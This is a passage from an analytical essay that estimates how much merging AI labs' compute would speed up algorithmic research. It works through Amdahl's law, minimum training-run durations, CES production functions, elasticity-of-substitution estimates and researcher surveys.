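None of these values comes from measuring an AI lab. The economic studies cover many companies or whole countries, where rivals hide their work from each other. A single lab can coordinate better, which suggests a higher λ. But research spending across an economy usually changes gradually, while a merger would more than triple a lab's compute at once and leave it little time to prepare good experiments, which suggests a lower λ. It is hard to know which difference matters more. Based on the economic estimates, a λ of 1 is probably optimistic, but they provide little basis for choosing between 0.4 and 0.7 for an AI lab.

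Trammell writes that how well AI research can run in parallel has "barely been studied". He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Every group would start from the same algorithms, which would help distinguish losses caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of later ideas.

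Cunningham and colleagues propose the easier method of asking managers at AI labs how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both would make progress 1.5 times as fast, λ would be about 0.6. The managers' answer about compute alone would give an estimate of ε, which matters most for a merger that adds chips but few researchers.

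## How much of AI research must be done in sequence?

A merged project can run more experiments at once, but some experiments can't start until others finish. Serial time is the calendar time spent on steps that must happen in sequence and that more parallel chips can't shorten. It limits the speedup from a merger even if no team repeats another's work.

### One turn of the research cycle

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers how they work. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Coming up with hypotheses took relatively little time, while coding and debugging took much more, even for senior people. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides a frontier lab's work into more than sixty tasks and arranges them in a cycle in which each stage needs particular inputs. For example, a team can't run a benchmark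 until someone has built the benchmark and the software around it.

The table shows one idea going through an imaginary 30-day cycle. The last column assumes that the merged project gives each run 3.5 times as many chips, as in the five-lab pool of late 2025, and that each run goes 3.5 times as fast.

| Step | What it waits for | Days before the merger | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and plan an idea | Results of the last cycle | 3 | 3 |
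| Write and debug the code | The plan | 7 | 7 |
| Small run | Working code | 3.5 | 1 |
| Analysis | Results of the small run | 3 | 3 |
| Larger run | A promising analysis | 10.5 | 3 |
| Integration with the lab's other improvements | Success in the larger run | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 30 | 20 |

The runs become 3.5 times as fast, shrinking from 14 days to 4, but the other steps still take 16 days, so the lab gets through cycles only 1.5 times as fast. This assumes that researchers sit idle during their runs. If they work on other projects in the meantime, faster runs save them less time.

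Faster coding would make the extra chips more useful. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman coder partly as an AI that does research coding 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. With such an AI, seven days of coding would take a few hours. Runs would then take up more of the cycle, and the same extra chips would speed up the cycle by a factor of 1.8 instead of 1.5.

### Why a training run has a minimum duration

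The table also assumes that a run with 3.5 times the chips runs 3.5 times as fast, which is not always possible. To train a language model, a lab gives it a batch of text, works out how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts the text better, and makes the adjustment. It then repeats this with the next batch. Each of these optimisation steps starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order.

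Each step also contains work that must be done in order. A model consists of layers, and each layer uses the previous layer's output. After the last layer, the calculation goes backward through the layers to find the adjustments. When many chips share the work of one layer, they must exchange results before the next layer can start. Each exchange takes a few microseconds, however many chips the lab has.

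Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, studied how far these two dependencies, between batches and between layers, limit the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains their result with a simple formula, which implies that

minimum duration = number of steps × 4 × number of layers × latency

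Latency is the time one exchange takes. The factor of 4 comes from the two large multiplications in each layer, because chips exchange results after each one in both the forward and backward passes. With Epoch AI's figures of 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.

Suppose a lab trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), in batches of 4 million tokens. The run needs 5 million sequential steps, which take at least six hours because of latency. Real runs take far longer. Meta spent about two months training Llama 3.1 405B, which has less than half as many parameters, on around 16,000 chips. Adding chips could therefore shorten runs a lot before latency became the limit. Most experiments use much smaller models, whose minimum training time is only minutes.

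In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that latency would prevent training runs above about 10^31 operations from finishing within three months. That limit was hundreds of thousands of times the size of the largest run at the time, but it depends heavily on the deadline. By the simple formula, halving the time allowed halves the number of parameters the model can have. The smaller model also needs only half as much text, so the largest possible run is a quarter of the size.

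They expected efficiency to fall much earlier, at about 10^28 operations, because chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. At 2024 growth rates, labs would have reached that size in about three years. Larger batches could postpone the problem, since a lab that uses more text per step needs fewer steps. Epoch AI calculated that efficiency would not fall until about 3 × 10^30 operations if batches could grow as quickly as Zhang and colleagues had just reported.

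Labs can't enlarge batches indefinitely, though. Above a certain point, called the critical batch size, the model learns less and less from the extra text. Research since 2024 suggests that this limit is looser in some kinds of training than in others. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) found that the classic theory of critical batch size doesn't fit a training schedule that many labs now use. Under that schedule, the most data-efficient batch size grows as the model improves, so a lab can use more chips later in the run. *Seesaw* (2025) describes a method of enlarging batches at set points during training. The method cut serial running time by about 36% without making the model worse.

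But when a lab runs short of new text and trains on the same text repeatedly, smaller batches work better. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that even with a fixed deadline, a small batch on fewer chips can produce a better model than a large batch on more chips. Extra chips would do little to shorten such a run. If the larger run in the table could go only twice as fast, the cycle would take 22 days instead of 20, and the speedup would fall from 1.5 to 1.3.

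Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, adds another wait. The model has to finish a round of attempts before the lab can update it and start the next round. It writes each attempt one token at a time, so more chips allow more attempts at once but don't make the longest one finish much sooner. If the longest attempt in each round takes ten minutes, a thousand rounds take at least 10,000 minutes, or about a week.

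Better algorithms can reduce the number of rounds. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) presents a method that needed 3.2 to 4.9 times fewer rounds to match the best score of a standard method. Each round took about 1.5 times as long, so the total time fell by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. The test used four H100 chips throughout, so the gain came entirely from the method. A merger would bring this kind of gain only if it helped researchers find such methods sooner.

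### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic in the 30-day example is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to show the limits of parallel computing. Let s be the share of the original time that extra chips can't shorten. If the rest goes m times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

In the example, s is 16/30, or 0.53. Labs don't publish how their research time divides up, so the table gives results for three possible values of s.

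| s | Speedup, m = 2.5 | Speedup, m = 3.5 | Speedup with unlimited chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

A lab whose researchers spend half their time waiting for runs can at most double its pace by shortening the runs. The first extra chips help the most. With s at 0.5, doubling the compute makes research 33% faster, and doubling it again adds only another 20%. The compute elasticity ε equals 1 − s for very small increases in compute and falls as the merger gets larger. At the same s, it starts at 0.5 and averages only 0.35 for the whole five-lab pool.

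Amdahl's law describes a fixed job, such as finishing the same series of experiments sooner. It doesn't account for using extra compute to try more ideas at each step. The merged project in the example has 3.5 times as much compute, but needs only 1.5 times as much to complete 1.5 times as many cycles. If teams take turns on the chips, it can run 2.3 times as many experiments in each cycle.

If progress per cycle rises with the square root of the number of experiments, each cycle brings about 1.5 times as much progress. Cycles also come 1.5 times as often, so research goes 2.3 times as fast. That is an elasticity of about 0.66, compared with 0.32 for shorter runs alone. The larger speedup is possible only if researchers can plan and code all the extra experiments.

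Using Amdahl's law to further reduce a speedup based on the parallelization exponent λ would double-count some of the time researchers spend waiting for earlier results. Economists estimate λ from real research, which already includes this waiting.

### Deep and shallow research programmes

Whether it is better to speed up each step or try more things at once depends on which experiments need results from others. A dependency graph shows this by drawing an arrow from each experiment to those that have to wait for it. Here is a small one for a lab that wants to improve three parts of its training method and then combine them:

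- architecture: small run → larger run → combined run
- training data: small run → larger run → combined run
- optimiser: small run → larger run → combined run

All three lines lead to the same combined run, so there are seven experiments. If each takes a week and the lab can run only one at a time, the programme takes seven weeks. If the lab can run three at a time, it takes three weeks. Being able to run more than three at once doesn't shorten the programme further, because the longest path through the graph has three steps.

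A research programme is deep if it has long chains of dependent experiments, and wide if it has many independent lines of experiments. The next table compares three programmes of 14 one-week experiments. The lab can run two at a time before the merger and seven after it.

| Programme | Weeks before | Weeks after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines of seven experiments | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Two lines of four and two of three | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |
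| Seven lines of two experiments | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |

All three programmes take the same time before the merger, but the deepest gains nothing from it, while the widest speeds up in proportion to the added compute. So you can't tell from a lab's past pace how much it would gain. In a deep programme, there is a hard limit on how much research can usefully be done at once, a possibility Trammell also raises.

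A lab can sometimes avoid waiting for an experiment's result by running the possible follow-ups at the same time. Suppose an experiment has two possible results, and each calls for a different follow-up. The lab can run all three experiments in the same week and ignore the follow-up it didn't need. It then moves forward two steps instead of one, so three times the compute doubles its pace, for an elasticity of 0.63. The compute needed rises quickly, since going three steps in a week takes seven experiments. This approach also works only if researchers can list the possible results in advance and prepare for each one. After a surprising result, which may be the most valuable kind, they still have to work out what to test next before they can continue.

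One participant in an online debate about AI takeoff suggested using graphs like these to settle how much serial work matters, because both sides were relying mostly on intuition. Some pictured research as a deep, narrow tree and expected almost no speedup, while others pictured a wide tree with many ways around any slow step. Another participant doubted that toy graphs would add much to looking at how labs already divide their work. That doubt seems right when it comes to measuring the speedup, because the answer depends entirely on the graph's shape, and nobody outside the labs has drawn a graph of real research.

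### Does AI 2027 bet against Amdahl's law?

The debate was about the takeoff forecast behind AI 2027, in which AI systems greatly speed up research without much extra compute. Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, pointed out that by the forecast's estimates, human researchers with a fixed amount of compute would need well over a century to reach superintelligence. The forecast fits this work into a few years by assuming that AI speeds up research about 5-fold at first and eventually 2,000-fold. Newman argued that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every detail of the work, and that Amdahl's law often starts to matter at a 2-fold speedup.

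AI 2027 had anticipated this objection. It describes an AI that chooses experiments extremely well but carries them out no faster. It argues that even if carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, progress could more than double in speed, because the lab would learn more from each experiment. Newman replied that AI research involves many different activities, and that excellence at one can't make up for slowness at all the others. In his example, research consists of 200 activities, and AI fails to speed up ten of them. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can never go more than 100 times as fast.

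The defenders answered that the forecast's superhuman researcher is, by definition, at least as good as people at every part of the job and about 30 times as fast, so it would speed up those ten activities too. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this and withdrew the objection for AIs that meet the definition. He remained unsure that research could go so fast while compute, outside data and the number of human experts stayed roughly fixed.

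The defenders' answer doesn't apply to a merger, because it relies on workers thinking faster, whereas a merger gives the same workers more chips. Planning, coding and analysis take as long as before, so Amdahl's law applies to a merger much more directly than to the forecast Newman was criticising.

### A year's compute in a week

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland defend large speedups with a thought experiment about three companies that use the same total amount of compute over very different periods.

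| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier lab | Like a frontier lab's after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

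AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects this should also expect AutomatedCorp to achieve far more than NormalCorp, because the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

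The returns to making researchers faster and better seem unlikely to drop suddenly at exactly the human level. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that a species which thought 50 times as slowly as humans could claim that its own labs had reached such a drop, and it would be wrong. Their argument doesn't show how quickly returns fall beyond the human level.

The comparison between SlowCorp and NormalCorp is more relevant to mergers. In calendar terms, SlowCorp is a lab with 50 times NormalCorp's chips, a fifth of its staff and none of its best people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match what SlowCorp does in its week. So 50 times the chips would make research at most about five times as fast, which implies an elasticity of at most roughly 0.4. SlowCorp's smaller and weaker staff lower that figure, and a merger that kept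 the labs' researchers would speed up research more.

Another feature of the thought experiment pushes the figure up. Readers are supposed to leave out the minimum duration of a run by ignoring any trouble SlowCorp has in spreading its work across so many chips, and any advantage AutomatedCorp gets from being able to run experiments for years. One reader found this impossible to ignore and proposed a different SlowCorp, with 200,000 chips running for 50 years and staff who work one four-hour session a year. Its total compute and working hours are about the same as the original's. The reader expected it to achieve much more, because ten times the chips don't usually make a training run ten times as fast.

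Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considered a similar limit. If it is important to do experiments in series, and each takes some minimum time, then a lab can fit only so many into a day, however much compute it has. Extra effort would bring nearly proportional gains at first and then much smaller ones, and a tenfold speedup might stay out of reach. Davidson thinks this limit will matter somewhat but doubts it is severe. The same reasoning would imply that other sciences reach a size beyond which more research is pointless, and he says this has never happened. That is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but an elasticity of 0.2 would fit the history of science just as well.

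### Ways to shorten the wait

Much of the debate is about whether labs can shorten the sequence itself. Newman's *When Decades Become Days* supposes that AI chooses experiments 10 times as well, learns 5 times as much from each, avoids bugs that would have ruined half of them, and uses a twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment. Multiplied together, these improvements would make research 2,500 times as productive. Newman calls any one of them a remarkable achievement.

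Smaller experiments save the most in that example, and they also finish sooner. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that labs may be able to rely on experiments that use a shrinking fraction of their compute. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size. Davidson reasons that if such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress would have slowed.

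Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a team at the University of Chicago, is less hopeful. It reports that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and test, and that researchers couldn't simply have found them on small models and scaled them up. One of the researchers Owen interviewed also described training methods that had never worked on small models but worked on large ones. This evidence and the more hopeful finding can both be right if most improvements show up in small experiments but a few very important ones don't.

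The Chicago result is more encouraging for a merger. If important discoveries need large runs, the leading lab can run only a few at a time, and 3.5 times the compute lets it test several large ideas at once instead of one after another. The lab gains less from its rivals' chips if small experiments are enough, because it can already run a great many of them.

Stopping bad experiments early saves time without any new chips. Suppose a lab tests ten ideas in turn, with a ten-day run for each, and only the last one works. This takes 100 days. If the lab can recognise a failure after two days, it needs only 28 days, two for each of the nine failures and ten for the success. Researchers interviewed by Forethought for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected that abundant AI labour could save time this way by constantly monitoring every experiment, and that it could also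 remove subtle bugs. Having enough chips to test all ten ideas at once would cut the time to ten days, which is a tenfold speedup for a lab that can't spot failures early but only a 2.8-fold speedup for one that can.

Better choices save even more, since a lab that picks the right idea first doesn't have to wait for failed experiments. In the exchange with Newman, Greenblatt estimated that much better judgement and flawless coding could make a given amount of experiment compute over 100 times as useful. He based this partly on how much more the best researchers seem to get out of compute than typical ones, and extrapolated well beyond the human range.

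Faster chips would shorten every run, including those that can't use more chips. But a merger supplies more chips, not faster ones, and counting them in H100-equivalents doesn't distinguish between the two. According to Epoch AI, hardware makers have improved latency more slowly than any other major aspect of chip performance since 2017. A merged project could still reserve the labs' fastest and best-connected chips for the runs that hold up the most other work, and use the older ones for experiments that nobody is waiting for.

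## Can extra compute make up for a fixed number of researchers?

A merger that pools chips but not people gives each researcher more compute. This can replace some of their thinking, because a team with spare chips can test ten versions of an idea instead of working out which is best. But researchers still have to come up with the idea, write the code and make sense of the results.

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The debate about AI research mostly uses the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

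F = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- F is research effort, which drives the pace of algorithmic progress.
- K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Both equal 1 before the merger, so F does too. L counts only people here, although AI systems that run on chips can also supply labour.
- α (alpha) is how much compute matters at the starting mix. The first 1% of extra compute raises F by about α%.
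- ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ).

When σ is 0, research needs a fixed number of chips per researcher, and any extra chips sit idle. When σ is between 0 and 1, the inputs are complements, so adding only one of them helps less and less, and F approaches a ceiling. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for having none of the other.

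In the AI 2027 merger, K rises to 2.5. With α at 0.5 and the same researchers as before, the formula gives:

- σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1): F = 1/(0.5/2.5 + 0.5) = 1.43
- σ = 1 (ρ = 0): F = 2.5^0.5 = 1.58
- σ = 2 (ρ = 0.5): F = (0.5 × 2.5^0.5 + 0.5)^2 = 1.67

Even if chips and researchers were perfectly interchangeable, F would rise only to 1.75, because the merger leaves half of the inputs unchanged.

### Who moves with the chips

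If the other labs' researchers come too, staff also grows 2.5 times. F then rises 2.5 times whatever σ is, because the ratio of compute to researchers hasn't changed. The next table adds a case in which only half of those researchers come. Its last column shows the first-day speedup, F^λ, where the parallelization exponent λ reduces the gain from doing more research at once.

| Researchers after the merger | F at σ = 0.5 | F at σ = 1 | F at σ = 2 | Speedup at σ = 1, λ = 0.5 |
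|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1.43 | 1.58 | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| 1.75 times as many | 2.06 | 2.09 | 2.11 | 1.45 |
| 2.5 times as many | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.58 |

Getting half of the other labs' researchers to join the project raises F far more than changing σ from 0.5 to 2 does. It also makes σ almost irrelevant, because the project no longer has to use chips to make up for many missing researchers.

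The figure 1.58 appears twice in the table with different meanings. In the first row, it is the research effort from pooling compute alone, before any parallelization penalty, while in the last row it is the speedup from pooling everything, after the penalty. A forecaster who takes the square root of the compute multiple should therefore say which one they mean. If the penalty applies, pooling compute alone gives a speedup of only 1.26, a compute elasticity of 0.25.

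A government can make a company sell its chips more easily than it can make researchers work for a former rival. In AI 2027, many researchers join OpenBrain voluntarily. The formula treats all researchers as equally good, so losing a few exceptional ones could slow research more than the table shows.

### How much compute matters today

The value α = 0.5 comes from Davidson's analysis for Forethought. He reasons that neither researchers nor compute can be a hard limit today, because labs pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more compute. This argument supports a value well away from 0 and 1, but not 0.5 in particular.

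Labs' spending gives a more precise estimate of α, the percentage by which 1% more compute raises research effort. If the last dollar a lab spent on chips did more for research than the last dollar it spent on staff, the lab would move money from staff to chips until both did the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues show that at that point, α equals compute's share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates this share at 0.59 to 0.75 and uses 0.67.

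Company accounts for 2025 fit that range. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters, so compute was 75% of the two combined. Compute's share was 72% at Z.ai in the first half and at least 59% at Anthropic, whose staff figure includes other expenses. These figures count final training runs as research compute. Excluding those runs, using the shares Denain and Wu estimated, lowers compute's share to about 70% at both Chinese companies. Excluding staff who don't do research would raise the shares again.

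The next table shows F for m = 2.5 with the same researchers as before.

| α | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 0.9 | 2.17 | 2.28 | 2.32 |

For a merger of this size, α matters more than σ. The bottom row is close to AI 2027's assumption that labour is abundant and compute limits research. Its values are close to those from the proportional rule even when σ is low.

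The top row is also possible, because spending shares measure α only if labs can hire as many good researchers as they want at the going salary. If they can't, or if hiring too fast disrupts their work, researchers matter more than their share of spending suggests. One participant in an online discussion guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. Those guesses imply an α of about 0.3, even though Anthropic spends more on compute than on staff.

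People use "compute bottleneck" to mean either a high α or a low σ, which have opposite effects on a merger. A high α means compute is scarce today, so pooling it helps a lot, while a low σ means neither input can replace the other, so pooling compute alone helps less. Ho and Whitfill use their α of two-thirds to argue that AI labour working with a fixed stock of chips would have only a third of the effect that simpler models predict, but the same α makes pooling chips look more worthwhile.

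### A bottleneck that may come late

Most of the debate about σ concerns the reverse of a merger, in which huge numbers of AI researchers share a fixed stock of chips. Davidson asked whether a shortage of compute would prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI had argued that it might, citing an estimate that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. With α at 0.5, that would limit AI progress to about six times today's pace, however many AI researchers were added.

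The formula is symmetric when α is 0.5, so the same ceiling applies to unlimited compute with a fixed staff. The table compares the ceilings with the gain from pooling compute alone.

| σ | ρ | Ceiling on F | F at m = 2.5 | F at m = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0 | None | 1.58 | 1.87 |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, and thinks nearly all of them are too low for AI research. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because abundant AI labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. Factories have few comparable ways to save on machinery. The economic estimates also leave out workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. AI research also has several routes to progress, some of which need little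 compute, so a lab can take the least constrained one.

He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, he argues, a shortage of compute makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The formula gives these results for fixed compute:

| Increase in labour | F at ρ = 0 | F at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 |
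| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 |

A threefold gap at 1,000 times the labour is arguably not small, but the broad pattern holds. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

### Bob and the abacus

One reader objected that Davidson's calculation treats today's mix of chips and people as balanced, though the same calculation would give absurd answers in other eras. In a hypothetical world with today's chips, the only AI researcher is Bob, who is as able as a typical lab employee but thinks at a tenth of the speed. People there who applied the formula with a low σ would conclude that billions of superintelligent AIs could do research only about four times as fast as Bob, but today's labs are already far more than four times as fast as he is.

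The reader's other example is closer to a merger because it concerns compute. If the labs had all their present staff but their only computer was a man with an abacus, the same calculation would imply that modern chips could speed up their research only about fourfold.

The reader also pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour grew by three or four. If σ were low, labour should have become the limit long ago. Labs should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, which the reader considered clearly false.

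Davidson accepted the historical argument against the simple formula, and said it made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2. But he didn't think the two imaginary worlds showed that he had misjudged the starting point. Bob couldn't use the chips he already had, so nobody in his world would pay for more, and nobody would set α at 0.5. In our world, labs want both more chips and more researchers.

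He also thought the objection could be met by replacing compute in the formula with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest training run. That number may even have fallen over the past decade. If effective research labour grew only about tenfold in that time, a σ of about 0.7 would fit the history reasonably well.

### What carries over to a merger

Davidson's conclusion that the bottleneck arrives late applies even more strongly to a merger, which multiplies compute by 2.5 or 3.5 rather than by thousands. In the table of ceilings, raising the ceiling from 2 to infinity raises F at m = 2.5 only from 1.43 to 1.58.

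His warning about extrapolation matters much less, because economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, and a merger would take the ratio only a little beyond that range. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly warns that the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, but a merger doesn't involve such amounts.

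Other arguments for a high σ don't apply to a merger that only adds chips, because its researchers become neither smarter nor faster. Davidson also notes that economists find higher values of σ over longer periods, perhaps because businesses gradually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. He thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks, but people would probably need months to change how they work. The merged project might therefore start with a low σ and gain more from its chips later.

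Another of the reader's examples was a company staffed by aliens who think ten times as slowly as people. Davidson's response is the best argument in this debate for expecting extra chips to stay useful. He thought more compute would still help the aliens, because they could search automatically through many model designs and run every experiment at a large scale. He added that evolution produced intelligence through an enormous number of trials with almost no thought. His argument counts against a σ of 0, though blind search might need a great many chips for each discovery.

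### Estimating σ from labs' choices

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu followed up Davidson's analysis by estimating σ for AI labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how labs changed their mix of chips and people as prices changed. For a lab that keeps its costs as low as possible, the CES function implies

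ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab with a σ of 1 doubles its compute per researcher. A lab with a σ of 0 doesn't change it.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which would make chips and researchers strong substitutes. With α = 0.5 and m = 2.5, pooling compute alone would multiply F by 1.68.

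Whitfill and Wu's other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, as Davidson suggested. Training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. Labs kept paying for these experiments instead of shifting spending toward researchers. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. Taken literally, a σ of 0 means that more near-frontier experiments are useless without more researchers.

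The two versions still disagree when Whitfill and Wu change the sample or method:

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

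Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would make chips and researchers weak complements, not substitutes. They also argue that if the raw-compute version were right, accounting for training compute shouldn't change its estimate, but doing so changes the estimate enormously. This is evidence against the higher figure, but it doesn't show that the lower one is correct.

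The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which would make the rest of that compute about nine times as large as the final runs. Getting the ratio wrong would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over time.

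The assumption weakens the near-frontier version most, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. The estimate of σ then depends entirely on changes in labs' headcounts, which include staff who don't do research.

In 2026, Whitfill and Wu joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive. Their paper proposes giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI labour instead of people to save money. No one has done this yet, so modellers mostly take σ from elsewhere. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but his σ measures how well AI labour can replace human labour, not how well experiments can. If 0.61 did apply to experiments, pooling compute alone would multiply F by 1.48 at m = 2.5.

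The difference between Whitfill and Wu's two versions also affects how a merged project should use its chips. If research depends on raw compute, the project can train a larger model and still do more research, but if it depends on near-frontier experiments, a larger model means each of those experiments needs more compute. Suppose the project uses 2.5 times the compute for experiments and also makes its final training run 2.5 times as large. It can then run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, so without extra researchers its research goes no faster. If it instead keeps the training run at its old size, it can run 2.5 times as many, and with α = 0.5 and σ = 1, F rises by a factor of 1.58.

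## What do surveys and measurements say about the return to compute?

Forecasters have mostly estimated the compute elasticity (ε) by asking researchers how much they would benefit from extra compute. AI 2027's takeoff supplement, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, reports answers to two such questions: how much faster "your overall research progress" would be with ten times your current compute, and how much slower it would be with a tenth of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the data as informal and nonscientific.

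In a Twitter poll, 185 people answered the question about extra compute, and the median answer was towards the high end of the range from a 1.2 to a 2 times speedup. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers answered both questions. With ten times the compute, their median estimate was 1.18 times their current speed, and answers ranged from 1.01 to more than 1.5. With a tenth of the compute, the median was 0.6 times, and answers ranged from 0.2 to 1 (no slowdown).

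Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 to get a figure for researchers at frontier labs. They thought the Slack group did less compute-intensive work than the people in the Twitter poll, whose work might in turn be less compute-intensive than that of frontier researchers. A summary elsewhere in the supplement attributes the 0.4 to a survey, but it is a guess that starts from six people's answers.

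Each answer converts into an elasticity with the formula

ε = log(change in speed) / log(change in compute)

For example, a speedup of 2 from ten times the compute gives log 2 / log 10, or 0.30. The table applies the formula to the polls and to three other estimates, which the rest of this section explains.

| Estimate | Compute | Speed | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack poll, six people | × 10 | × 1.18 | 0.07 |
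| Twitter poll, 185 people | × 10 | × 1.2 to 2 | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Slack poll, six people | ÷ 10 | × 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Slack figure, lowered for frontier researchers | ÷ 10 | × 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Supplement's extrapolation | ÷ 30 | × 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Supplement's guess about a single team | × 5 | × 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Online guess about a whole lab | ÷ 5 | × 0.5 | 0.43 |

All of these are far below 1, the value under the proportional rule. Even the Slack respondent who depended most on compute expected to keep a fifth of their speed with a tenth of the chips, which gives an ε of 0.70.

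### Gains and losses

If ε were the same for every change in compute, people who expect to go 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute would expect to go 0.85 times as fast with a tenth of it. The Slack group's median answer for a tenth was 0.6, so they expected a cut to slow them down much more than an increase would speed them up.

This is what the CES formula in Davidson's analysis for Forethought predicts when chips and researchers are complements. With a fixed staff, adding compute raises research effort only up to the ceiling described earlier, while removing compute pushes it towards zero. The formula reproduces both Slack medians if α is about 0.12 and σ is about 0.64. The elasticity is then 0.12 for very small increases in compute, and averages 0.09 over a 3.5-fold increase and 0.07 over a tenfold one. An elasticity estimated from a question about ten times the compute therefore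 slightly understates the return to a merger, which would multiply compute by less.

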